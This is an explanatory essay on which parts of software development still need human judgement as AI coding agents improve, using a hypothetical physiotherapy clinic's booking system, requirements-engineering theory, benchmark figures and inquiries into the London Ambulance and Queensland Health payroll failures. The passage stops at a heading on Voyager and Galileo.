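# Where software development needs human judgement when AI writes the code: early requirements and mature systems

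## How software is made and what AI now does in it

Software development is the work of finding out what a program should do, writing it, checking it, and changing it for as long as people use it. Until a few years ago people wrote nearly every line, but AI systems now write much of the code in many projects. OpenAI develops some of the strongest models, and its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. Programmers disagree about which parts of the work still depend on people. Some point to the beginning of a project, and others to the long period after a system has users.

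### One commission, from first conversation to later change

Imagine a physiotherapy clinic with four practitioners and one receptionist, who takes every booking by telephone and writes it in a paper diary. The manager wants patients to book online and hires a developer.

Their first conversation is about requirements. A requirement is something the people a software system serves need to be true once it is in use. For example, patients should be able to book at midnight, no two of them should get the same slot, and fewer of them should forget to come. The manager states some requirements, but others are unspoken, such as the receptionist's habit of keeping the last slot before lunch free for someone in acute pain. Finding out requirements is called elicitation. The developer can ask questions, sit with the receptionist for a morning, or show the staff a rough trial version and watch where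 they hesitate.

The developer uses the requirements to write a specification, which describes what the software must do precisely enough that someone can check code against it. For example, if the requirement is that fewer patients forget to come to the clinic, the developer might specify that the system sends a text message 24 hours before each appointment. The program can meet that specification while patients go on forgetting, if half the telephone numbers on file are out of date.

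The developer also makes the early decisions about structure, data, interfaces and security that later code depends on. Suppose she stores each appointment as one patient, one practitioner and one time. This is the natural choice for a clinic that treats people one at a time. Three years later, the clinic starts a back-pain class for eight people, but every part of the program that counts free slots, sends reminders or prints invoices assumes one patient per appointment.

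During implementation, the developer turns the specification into working code and writes tests, small programs that run the code on known input and compare the result with the correct one. One test might send two requests for the same slot at the same instant and check that exactly one succeeds. Before paying, the clinic carries out an acceptance test to check that the delivered software behaves as the clinic required. For example, the receptionist might book a mock week of appointments that includes cancellations and a late arrival. When several programmers share the code, a programmer who finishes a change opens a pull request, which submits the change for review. A maintainer, the person who decides which changes enter the project's code, then merges it, sends it back or refuses it.

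Release puts the software into use, and all changes after the first release count as maintenance. Maintenance includes repairs, such as fixing reminders that arrive an hour late after the clocks go forward in March; adaptation, such as when the company that delivers the text messages changes its interface; and new features, such as the class for eight.

The commission began as a "greenfield" project, meaning software built from scratch. Five years later it is a mature, or "brownfield", system, with users, a history of changes, and existing code that any new work must fit. One line of that code blocks bookings from new patients after three o'clock on Thursdays. The developer who wrote it has left, and no comment explains it. The clinic may have needed the rule because it lent its largest room to another practice on Thursdays, and that arrangement may or may not still be in place.

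### What coding agents can do

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a code base, edits it, runs programs and tests, and works through a task in many steps. A language model does the reasoning, and ordinary software called a "scaffold" gives the model its tools and returns the result of each action. A developer might type two sentences asking an agent to add a waiting list to the booking system. The agent then searches the files for the code that handles cancellations, writes a new function, runs the tests, reads the error message if one fails, edits the code again, and opens a pull request.

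How large a job an agent can manage is harder to state than it looks. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, where Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it in March 2025. They called it the time horizon: the human working time of tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length. The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. Such a curve has the form

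p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and b governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the horizon.

A two-hour horizon, then, measures the difficulty of tasks, not the agent's running time; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the agent has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

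*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's latest horizons in November 2026. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes the figure from The Information, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 it was about an hour. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives two figures in between, about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the twelve-hour figure literally because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

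The newer figures need similar care. METR's older set of tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. The new set adds much longer tasks, but Faisal points out that most of its human times are estimates. This uncertainty affects the time horizons more than how fast they double. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

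METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with the code. METR therefore likens a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do in two hours. Someone who had looked after the clinic's booking system for five years would finish many jobs on it much sooner than a newcomer, so a horizon of a working week does not mean that an agent can take over a week of that person's work.

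The Remote Labor Index comes closer to commissioned work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, far from all of them software, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index*, the October 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues that introduced it, reported a best score of 2.5%. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.2* reports 41.3% for that model, released in November 2026, compared with 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1, its direct predecessor. The best score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the best agent still falls short of the professional on most projects. The agent also receives each project after a client has worked out what to ask for, and in the clinic's case working that out was a good part of the labour.

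Agents do worse on companies' everyday work than their horizons would suggest. In November OpenAI published figures on its own researchers' use of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a trained model. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses such company data to estimate horizons for real work at a stricter standard of 80% success. Its estimates are about nine minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, sixteen for OpenAI. Other people's extrapolations from METR's chart to the same standard are 41 and 33 times higher, respectively, but they are not METR's measurements, and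 research inside an AI company is unusual work. Still, the lower estimates are consistent with OpenAI's own report that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original, easily checked ones. These figures don't show how agents affect the speed of whole teams, which has been measured directly.

### Four things called "human judgement"

People who say that software still needs human judgement may mean any of four things: knowledge that only certain people hold, authority to choose between aims, skill at checking a result, or responsibility for that result. Better AI affects each of these differently.

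The clinic's receptionist knows that one practitioner runs twenty minutes late by midday, but no file records it. Better reasoning alone doesn't supply this fact, so a lot depends on whether an AI agent can ask the receptionist or work out the delay from two years of arrival times. Improvements in AI help here insofar as they produce agents that ask better questions and infer more from the records they have.

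The authority to make a decision comes with a role. The clinic can fill every appointment slot, which brings in more money but makes patients wait, or it can leave gaps, which shortens waits but brings in less. An agent might forecast both outcomes more accurately than the manager could, but the choice would still be the manager's until the clinic's owners gave it to someone or something else. At OpenAI, where agents take on harder tasks each month, people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company presents this as a way to keep humans in control. More capable agents would not by themselves be a reason to change it.

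AI can in principle match or exceed people at checking software, which includes both running the tests and noticing that no test covers a patient who cancels twice. It has improved at this, but unevenly. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, explains that this works well where a machine can score the answer and poorly where success is ill-defined or slow to show. METR's November report included a few tasks that are hard to score in this way. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them good enough to use. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, by Faisal's account, Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations,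 where a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". There are too few of these tasks to tell how fast the remaining gap will close.

Somebody also has to answer for failures, such as the booking system showing one patient's record to another. Better AI may make such failures rarer, but law and contract determine whom the patient complains to and whom a regulator fines. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that people cannot hand their understanding over to AI and that ownership of software depends on that understanding. If he is right, whoever answers for code has to keep understanding it, however good the agent becomes. The clinic's manager is an awkward case for this argument because she already answers to patients for a program she has never read and could not follow. She relies on the developer's understanding, and Ewerlöf's argument supports keeping the developer's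 role.

### The two claims

On one view, software development needs people most at the start. Only the clinic's staff know what they need, and they will not think to mention all of it, so someone has to draw it out of them before it can be specified. The system's foundations are also laid in those weeks, and a mistake in them affects everything built on top. Once the system has run for some years, the argument goes, its code, tests and record of past changes contain most of what the clinic wants. An agent can read all of that, and a wrong change soon fails a test, so people have less to add. Seldo (2026) makes a version of the point about requirements in *We are all Product Engineers now*. He finds agents very good at writing code but, for now, mediocre at reviewing, testing, fixing and running it. He assumes they will master those tasks too, since he sees no structural barrier. People would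 then be left with working out what other people want, which he holds that nobody can automate or scale.

The opposing view is that people matter most in mature systems. A booking system written from scratch resembles many others whose code the models learned from. It has no users to harm yet, and the agent can discard a poor first attempt and write another. The five-year-old system contains rules, like the one about Thursdays, that only a few people remember the reasons for. It also behaves in ways that nobody planned but that the receptionist has come to rely on. An agent that removes such a rule while tidying the code may break something no test covers, on a day when patients are waiting. Supporters of this view can cite METR's comparison of its tasks to a newcomer's work, because a newcomer is at the greatest disadvantage in an old system. Ewerlöf also grants that creating software has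 become much cheaper, but counters with the experience of people who have run it in production. On this view, agents take over the early work first, and the need for people who know a system grows as it ages.

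## What counts as an unspoken requirement

Both views depend on things that someone at the clinic knows but the developer, human or AI, does not. *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, describes where such gaps can occur, and its account has become the field's default.

### Facts, specification and requirement

Zave and Jackson separate the machine, which is the computer system to be built, from the environment, which is the part of the real world that the project concerns. The definitions here come from the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary drawn from their paper. Domain knowledge describes the environment as it is with or without the machine, for example that the clinic has four practitioners. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. A specification can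 mention only actions in which the machine takes part, so it can include the program sending a text message but not the patient reading it. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), which applies the account to AI agents, gives the example of a lift, where sending the control signal belongs to the specification and the lift's safe arrival at the right floor is the requirement.

The three fit together in one formula:

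W, S ⊢ R

W stands for the facts about the world, S for the specification and R for the requirement. (Zave and Jackson wrote K, for knowledge, instead of W.) The symbol ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows logically from the left. So if the facts are as stated and the software meets its specification, the requirement must hold.

In the clinic's case, the developer might write down the following:

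- R: Every patient with a booking gets treatment at the booked time.
- S: The program offers a slot only if the practitioner is on duty and has no other booking then, and it confirms one patient per slot.
- W: A practitioner who is on duty and has only one patient booked treats that patient on time.

Suppose a patient has a confirmed booking for ten o'clock on Tuesday. By S, her practitioner is on duty then and has nobody else booked. By W, that practitioner treats her on time. The same reasoning applies to every other patient with a confirmed booking, so R follows.

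The reasoning is valid, and a coding agent could implement S without a mistake, but W is false because the clinic has four practitioners and only three treatment rooms. The receptionist never had to mention this, because she never wrote a fourth name on the same line of the paper diary. In the program's first week, four patients book for ten on Tuesday, each with a different practitioner, and one has to wait in the corridor until half past. Every test still passes, but the guarantee never applied because it depended on W.

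The clinic can repair this in two ways. The developer can add the number of rooms to W and change S so that the program confirms at most three appointments for any time. Or the manager can rent a fourth room, which makes the original W true without changing the code.

The developer in this example had R on the list from the start but lacked a fact. In other cases, the requirement is missing. For example, a program that fills the receptionist's slot for acute pain violates no written requirement. The two gaps tend to occur together, because a missing fact usually means that the software has to do something nobody has asked for, such as counting rooms.

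Zave and Jackson also listed five conditions for finishing this work, which Jureta (2015) quotes in full in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*. The customer must accept each requirement, and the whole set must express "all the customer's desires" for the project. Each statement of domain knowledge must be true. The specification must keep to what the machine can do. One proof must show that R follows from W and S, and another that W and S do not contradict each other. The second proof matters because anything follows from a contradiction, so a specification at odds with the facts would "guarantee" every requirement. Only the last two conditions involve proof. People check the first two informally, by talking and looking, and the clinic's third room and its slot for acute pain were both missed at that stage.

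Zave sums up the paper by saying that the environment is the only thing that matters for requirements. The reason is clearest in *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), which describes a specification as giving the implementer enough information to build the machine without knowing more about the environment. Whoever wrote a complete and correct specification would therefore need to know a great deal about physiotherapy, while a coding agent working from it would need to know nothing about the subject.

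The formula treats each requirement as either met or unmet, so any two specifications that pass count as equally good. Jureta objects that customers also have optional wishes, and that choosing the best design then means comparing specifications. Two booking systems might both let practitioners treat every patient on time, while one gives the practitioners a proper lunch break and the other scatters their free time in ten-minute pieces. If nobody mentioned lunch, the proof gives no reason to choose the first system over the second.

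### Why people leave requirements unsaid

*Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) examines knowledge that a customer has but the analyst never receives. It gives four cases: the customer may withhold the knowledge for some advantage, fail to see its value, lack the words for it, or not realise that they have it. A requirement may also go unspoken because the developer never speaks to the person who knows it, or because nobody knows it yet. The reason affects whether a good question will bring the requirement out, or whether it takes a demonstration or even months of use.

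The manager will not mention that the clinic closes on Christmas Day, because it seems too obvious. People leave out a great deal in ordinary talk. *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering* (Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, 2013) says that this works as long as everyone shares an understanding of what goes unsaid, and causes confusion when they don't. The manager would answer a question about closing days at once, but the developer has to suspect that there is something to ask. A demonstration is more reliable, because the receptionist will object without being asked if a trial version offers eleven o'clock on 25 December. AI has an advantage with this kind of requirement, since a model's training data includes closing days in the code of many other booking systems, and it may add them unprompted. The training data is much less help when something is obvious only inside one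 clinic, as the three rooms were.

Other knowledge exists mainly as skill. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. We can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, but cannot say how. The clinic's receptionist can hear within seconds whether a caller needs the slot before lunch or can wait until Friday, but if the developer asks for her rule, she may say only that she gives the slot to whoever sounds worst. The developer would do better to have her sort twenty sample calls and note where her choices depart from that rule. Even that may not produce a complete rule, and the clinic may not need one. A line on the booking page asking patients in severe pain to telephone would leave the judgement with her. *Making Tacit Requirements Explicit*, by Gacitua, Ma and colleagues, reports that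 techniques for exposing tacit knowledge exist but are not universally used, and that the quality of requirements suffers as a result.

Questions work best when the knowledge is with someone the developer has not met. The clinic's bookkeeper could explain in a minute that one insurer pays only if the invoice names the referring doctor, but she works from home and missed the first meeting. The manager may not know about the rule, so asking the manager more about invoices or watching a demonstration in the manager's office is unlikely to reveal it. It is more useful to ask who else works from the diary or from anything copied out of it.

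Sometimes everyone knows about an issue but avoids mentioning it because they disagree. Suppose two of the practitioners are paid per session, and each thinks new patients should come to them first. For years the receptionist has shared new patients out by her own sense of fairness. If the developer raises the issue in a meeting, all four will agree that patients should see "whoever is free". The developer would learn more from private conversations. A trial version may reveal the disagreement even faster, because the program has to put someone's name at the top of the list, and alphabetical order will please only one of them. Even after the disagreement is out in the open, the developer has no definite requirement to find until the manager or the owners choose.

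The last kind is a need that nobody has recognised. Alistair Sutcliffe and Peter Sawyer discuss these "unknown unknowns" in a 2013 paper on elicitation. For example, once patients can book online, some may reserve three evening slots and cancel two at the last moment. Nobody did this by telephone, because they would have had to explain themselves to the receptionist, so the staff have no experience of it to report and showing them the system would not reveal the problem. A trial with fifty real patients might; otherwise the clinic will find out once the system is in use. It is still worth checking whether anyone else knows of the problem, since a developer who had built booking systems for hairdressers could have warned the clinic, and perhaps so could an AI model that had read about such systems.

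### Ambiguous wording, changed needs and coding errors

A program has to do something in every case, including those nobody mentioned. When an AI model writes the code, it decides what happens in those cases and usually does not report its decisions. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as one that the prompt does not state, that the code treats as true, and that could have been replaced by another that also fitted the prompt but made the program behave differently. For example, a model asked for a login system may hash the stored passwords with MD5. The code will pass every functional test, but MD5 is outdated and violates any modern security policy.

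Wu assembled 180 short programming tasks with ambiguous prompts. The code for each task contained at least two implicit assumptions, and 3.8 on average. Wu also tested whether models could list these assumptions. The lists were graded by F1 score, which combines the share of real assumptions found with the share of reported assumptions that are real, and has a maximum of 1. The best combination of open-source models scored 0.816. The best score fell to 0.66 when a description had to name the same design decision as the reference answer.

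Any programmer would recognise most of these assumptions, such as how the code treats badly formed input, which came up in 86% of tasks. They are very different from an assumption about the number of rooms in a clinic. Many are harmless, because the client would have accepted either choice. Still, a list like Wu's could act as a demonstration for people who can't read code. If it contained the line "only the practitioner's diary limits a slot", the manager might well think of the rooms.

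Some mismatches between software and its users come from ambiguous wording rather than an unspoken requirement. In these cases, somebody stated the requirement in words that fit more than one reading. The University of Waterloo's *The Requirements Iceberg and Various Icepicks Chipping at It*, a set of lecture slides, makes a similar distinction between situations that people misunderstood or misdescribed and situations that the requirements never mention. The two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose the manager says that patients may cancel without charge "up to a day before". The developer could take this to mean 24 hours before, or any time before midnight. A patient with an appointment at nine on Monday cancels at eight on Sunday morning. Both readings allow this, but the slot stays empty because nobody is at the desk on Sunday to ring the waiting list. The clinic needed a working day's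 notice. That requirement was unspoken, because no reading of the manager's sentence includes it, and clarifying the wording would not have helped.

A changed requirement is one that did not exist when the developer wrote the specification. The clinic's back-pain class is an example if nobody was planning it then. If one of the owners had been planning it from the beginning and nobody asked, it was an unspoken requirement that a better first conversation could have caught. Nobody can tell from the code which it was. The limit on open bookings is a harder case. The manager wants it now because patients reserve three slots and cancel two, but nobody wanted it before. In the formula, R has not changed, since the clinic always needed its slots to go to people who turn up. The new software changed the patients' behaviour, which is part of W. So the clinic needed the limit from the first day of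 online booking, although nobody knew it yet.

An unspoken requirement is a rule that the specification doesn't state, even if a competent developer would usually guess it. This differs from a coding error, which is a departure from the specification. If a booking system's specification allows one patient per practitioner at a time and the program confirms two, the code is wrong. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For instance, the booking system might let one patient book two practitioners for the same hour. The specification doesn't forbid this, but most programmers would call it a bug because a person can't be in two rooms at once. Yet a mother might find it useful for booking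 her two children side by side under her own name. Reading the code wouldn't show whether the system should allow it.

### What a proof leaves open

AI has made it much easier to show that code meets a specification. Unlike a test, formal verification proves mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in some range. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

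The proofs began from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Programmers had already written such tests for these libraries, and the project restated their expected outcomes as mathematical properties. Claude then wrote proofs, and the small core of Rocq, a separate proof-checking program, checked them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. The proofs show that the test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes, but they don't rule out other bugs in the libraries. They apply to a mathematical model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on one type of processor, RISC-V, with a fixed amount of memory.

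Almost everyone who runs software wants its libraries not to crash, so the project could apply that property to 123 libraries at once without interviewing users. The clinic's booking system could also be proved not to crash and still put four patients into three rooms. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project also proved something more specific, that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a method of compressing data, conforms to the published zlib standard. In that case too, people had already decided what the code should do, when they wrote the standard long before.

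Compression is also unusually well suited to proof because its subject matter is as exact as the program. Jackson gives the similar example of a geometrical computation, where the facts the programmer relies on are theorems. Most software deals with people and physical things, and he argues that any formal description of the facts about them is "inevitably imperfect". In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) compares a database to a car's engine, which has a simple and well-defined job, and a user interface to the car's seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. Keles is optimistic about verification but wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead say which properties they have proved.

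A property that seems sensible can still be too weak. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* recommends stating general properties and testing them on thousands of random inputs. Its example for a sorting function checks that no item in the result is larger than the one after it. A function that always returned an empty list would pass that check. Most people would consider the missing property, that the result contains the same items as the input, too obvious to mention.

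Specifications can also be wrong. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) reported a mistake in a verified cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. The mistake was in the formal specification of one step of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys. Symbolic Software was in a bitter public dispute with Cryspen at the time. The same month, Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) said the company was revising its documentation to state its guarantees more precisely. The reported mistake was made even though developers of a cryptographic library have a published standard to copy from, while the clinic's developer has only a manager, a receptionist and a paper diary.

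Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, foresaw that AI would make proofs easy to produce, because a checker rejects any faulty attempt and the model can try again, and that the difficulty would move to choosing the properties worth proving. He thought that writing a specification would still be far quicker than writing a proof by hand. The Imperial article is more pessimistic, saying that a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. These claims are compatible, because Kleppmann compares the specification with the proof, while the Imperial article compares it with the program.

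AI can also do some of the choosing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic, had a model turn one of the company's software packages into formal mathematics. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests fixing real bugs, including race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, consider this a success at finding bugs but say it does not yet answer whether the code is correct. A model can often recognise a race condition or a crash as a fault from the code alone, but it might never learn from the clinic's code how many rooms there are.

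### Brooks's distinction and whether it applies to AI

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, gave the classic argument that better tools cannot remove the difficulty of deciding what software should do. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986) he divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential work is deciding what data there is, how the parts relate and what should happen in each case. The accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting them to run. Brooks held that the great advances up to then, such as high-level programming languages, had reduced only the accidental part. If the essential part takes more than a tenth of the effort, removing everything else cannot make the work ten times faster. He expected little from the AI of his day because the hard part was deciding what to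 say. He also thought that clients do not know what they want, so he recommended building trial versions early and often.

On this view, a coding agent is an extremely good tool for the accidental part, and the clinic's three rooms belong to the essential part. In practice, the two are hard to separate. A programmer who writes the function for counting free slots by hand has to ask what makes a slot free, and may then think of rooms. The Imperial article likewise observes that people who write code themselves develop a specification in their heads as they go. Wu quotes a related complaint from the computer scientist Mary Shaw about "vibe coding", in which someone describes a program casually and lets AI write it. She thinks it skips the step from the language of the world to the language of the machine. If they are right, handing over the accidental work can also take away an opportunity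 to do the essential work.

The best objection to using Brooks's argument against AI is that he never used "essential" to mean "done by humans". He was writing about the work that remains when a tool makes programs easier to express. A compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions, does not help decide what a booking system should do. But a coding agent can propose how to store appointments, point out that two rules conflict and draft a policy on late cancellations, all of which Brooks would have counted as essential. His arithmetic limits the gains from a tool that speeds up only the accidental part of the work, and there is no reason in principle why AI should be restricted to that part.

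The objection shows that AI can help with more than typing, but it doesn't supply the missing facts. An agent with ten years of scanned diaries might notice that no line ever has more than three names. It couldn't tell from the diaries alone whether the clinic was short of rooms, short of patients or careful about noise, so it would have to ask. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents do ask. If the agent asks and learns that the clinic has only three rooms, it can limit the bookings or suggest renting a fourth room, but the manager still decides whether to pay for one.

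## What missing requirements have done to real projects

If the clinic's three-room limit comes to light in the first week of online booking, one patient waits in a corridor and the developer changes a rule. Similar gaps have done far more harm in larger organisations. Public inquiries into failed systems at an ambulance service in London and a state health department in Australia recorded who had known what and when. A study of two NASA spacecraft examined similar questions about teams of engineers. People wrote all of this software. The projects also suffered from problems such as haste, poor testing and bad management, which have to be separated from the effects of missing requirements.

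### Ambulance dispatch in London

In 1990 the London Ambulance Service, the largest in the world, still dispatched ambulances using paper forms. A call-taker wrote down the details, a conveyor belt carried the form across the control room, and an allocator chose a vehicle based on what crews had reported by radio. *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (South West Thames Regional Health Authority, 1993) describes the managers' plan to have a computer do nearly all of this. The software would track every ambulance and propose the best one for each call. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call-taker could send it without consulting anyone, and only the harder cases would go to a human allocator. No other British emergency service had tried to automate so much of its dispatching.

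A contract analyst wrote most of the requirements between autumn 1990 and February 1991, with help from the Service's systems manager. The document was so detailed that it left suppliers little room for their own ideas. The ambulance crews contributed little to it. Consultation between managers and staff was going badly at the time, and the unions were invited but at first were not keen for their members to take part.

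Crews sometimes took a different vehicle from the one assigned to them, and stations were used to choosing which ambulance to send. These habits did not fit the design, so the new software generated exception messages, which somebody in the control room had to clear by hand. Managers knew that stations chose their own ambulances, but they considered the practice outmoded and expected the computer to end it. They overlooked the requirement that dispatch keep working if crews carried on as before.

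In Zave and Jackson's terms, the specification depended on a false statement about the world, namely that the computer would always have correct information about where each ambulance was and whether it was free. But the radio had blind spots, and crews busy with an emergency did not always press the right status button. Some stopped pressing it after the equipment had made them send the same report repeatedly.

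Partial trials revealed much of this during the first nine months of 1992, including the trouble with swapped vehicles. The Service still put the whole system into use at seven in the morning on 26 October. At the same time, it stopped using paper records and rearranged the control room, which separated colleagues who were used to solving problems together. While calls were few, staff could cope with the errors. As calls increased, the computer lost track of more ambulances. It sent several ambulances to one patient, or sent one that was not the nearest, and produced exception messages faster than anyone could clear them. The growing queue slowed the system further. People who were waiting rang again, and the average wait for a call to be answered peaked at about ten minutes. Some ambulances took several hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Report prompts resignation of ambulance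 boss*. Yet on both days the Service carried fewer patients than on an average day that month.

The inquiry concluded that on 26 and 27 October the system "did what it had been designed to do", and that the design had fatal flaws. On 4 November, a minor programming error crashed the system, and the backup, which nobody had tested adequately, did not take over. Better code would have prevented that crash, but it would have done little about the October failure, because most of the wrong allocations came from wrong information about the ambulances.

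The system had cost £1.5 million to install, the Health Secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The harm to patients is uncertain. *Safety failure*, a short account of the collapse, repeats a belief that about 20 people died, but the inquiry noted that no coroner had found that a late ambulance caused a death. Delays may still have harmed patients.

A perfect account of how crews worked would not have rescued the project as managers had planned it. They demanded full operation by 8 January 1992, eleven months after advertising for suppliers. Consultants had told them to allow 19 months for a ready-made package and considerably longer for anything else. The managers chose a small software house with no experience of such systems, whose consortium had bid about £700,000 less than its nearest rival. Nobody tested all the parts together. The inquiry team believed that no software house could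 have delivered a workable system of that scope in the time. If managers had known what the crews knew, they might have asked for a more modest system or introduced it in stages. In a radio interview, Don Page, who led the inquiry, criticised the timescale, the lack of training and the managers' failure to listen to what staff had observed, according to Learning on Screen's catalogue entry for *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993).

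### Queensland Health's payroll

Fifteen years later, the Australian state of Queensland needed a new payroll program for its health department because the supplier of the old program, called LATTICE, was about to stop supporting it. *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry* (Chesterman, 2013) gives the history. The state signed a contract with IBM in December 2007 and wanted an interim replacement by the end of July 2008, with only the functions needed to roster and pay staff. IBM had about a month to settle what the system had to do, and received about A$910,000 for that work. It started from a payroll system built for the state's housing department, which had very few sets of pay rules, while Queensland Health had 221.

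The payroll clerks knew what it took to produce correct pay every fortnight. Chesterman, a retired judge, thought the best way to learn this was perhaps to sit beside a clerk and watch. IBM's staff never did, apparently because it would have taken "an enormous amount of time", and one of its managers assumed that Queensland Health already had the information. The Queensland Health official whose job was to pass on its requirements knew that IBM was relying on a particular document about them and did not warn the company against it.

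Many of the rules were already in writing. Pay and conditions in Australia depend on documents called awards. An IBM manager told the inquiry that if an award contained a rule Queensland Health had not mentioned, the system would not apply it, because nobody at IBM would know about it.

The underlying disagreement was about whose job it was to find out the requirements. IBM argued that a software developer knows what correct pay is only from what the customer says. Some state officials thought that because IBM had promised a payroll system, it owed them one that paid people correctly, whatever they had told it. Chesterman rejected both positions. He called the officials' view "grossly negligent", and he held that a company designing the system and claiming experience of such work had to do more than wait for instructions.

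Problems with the scope emerged within about six months. By the time the system went into use, the two sides had agreed to about 220 changes to the contract, many of them on the grounds that a requirement had been "missed". Acceptance testing found 2,422 defects. IBM charged for changes in scope, so the parties argued over whether a fault was a defect or a missed requirement. A traceability matrix, which links each agreed requirement to its design and its test, can settle such arguments, but this project had no agreed matrix. IBM tried to construct one afterwards, but by accepting it Queensland Health would also have accepted the incomplete list of requirements it was based on.

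The system went into use in March 2010, after ten abandoned attempts. A large number of staff were paid too much, too little or nothing. IBM's price had risen from A$6.2 million to A$25.7 million, and the work had taken three times as long as planned. The payroll workforce grew from 650 to about 1,000. Chesterman also cites an estimate of A$1.2 billion, but that is the projected cost of the payroll over eight years, not the cost of what IBM and the state had missed.

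Poor scoping was one of two related reasons he gave for the higher price. The other was that the state kept paying IBM to fix functions as they proved inadequate, when the original scope should have covered them. Neither can be given an exact figure. The largest single payment, A$9 million in 2009, was meant to settle the scope for good, but it was a commercially negotiated sum and nobody could say how much of it went on each item. Other payments had nothing to do with missed requirements. The state paid about A$3.4 million for changes that followed from new legislation and pay agreements, and A$1.85 million for a change that moved the launch from November 2009 to March 2010.

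The failures in paying staff also had several causes, and some were coding errors. When two files were created in the same second, the program gave them the same time code and processed only one. The rostering software sometimes reported that a roster had failed when it had succeeded, so clerks submitted it again and added to the load. Officials feared that LATTICE would fail before it was replaced, so they launched the new system even though the test manager had warned them of serious faults and his team had tried only 60% of the planned scenarios.

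Queensland Health had also moved payroll work from individual hospitals to regional hubs. Rosters were no longer handled by clerks who knew them, and some of the new staff could not read the managers' shorthand, such as "ML" for "morning late", which meant a start at ten o'clock. The old arrangement had for years met an unspoken requirement that whoever processed a roster could understand it, and after the reorganisation that requirement was no longer met.

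Some witnesses blamed a different requirement, saying that a new rule left anyone without a roster unpaid. Chesterman found that the same rule had existed under LATTICE and called it "a distraction". The official who later ran the system listed 456 faults that her team had fixed by July 2013, and in her opinion none of them came from new or changed requirements. Some could still have come from requirements missing since the first month, which would be neither new nor changed.

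### Voyager and Galileo

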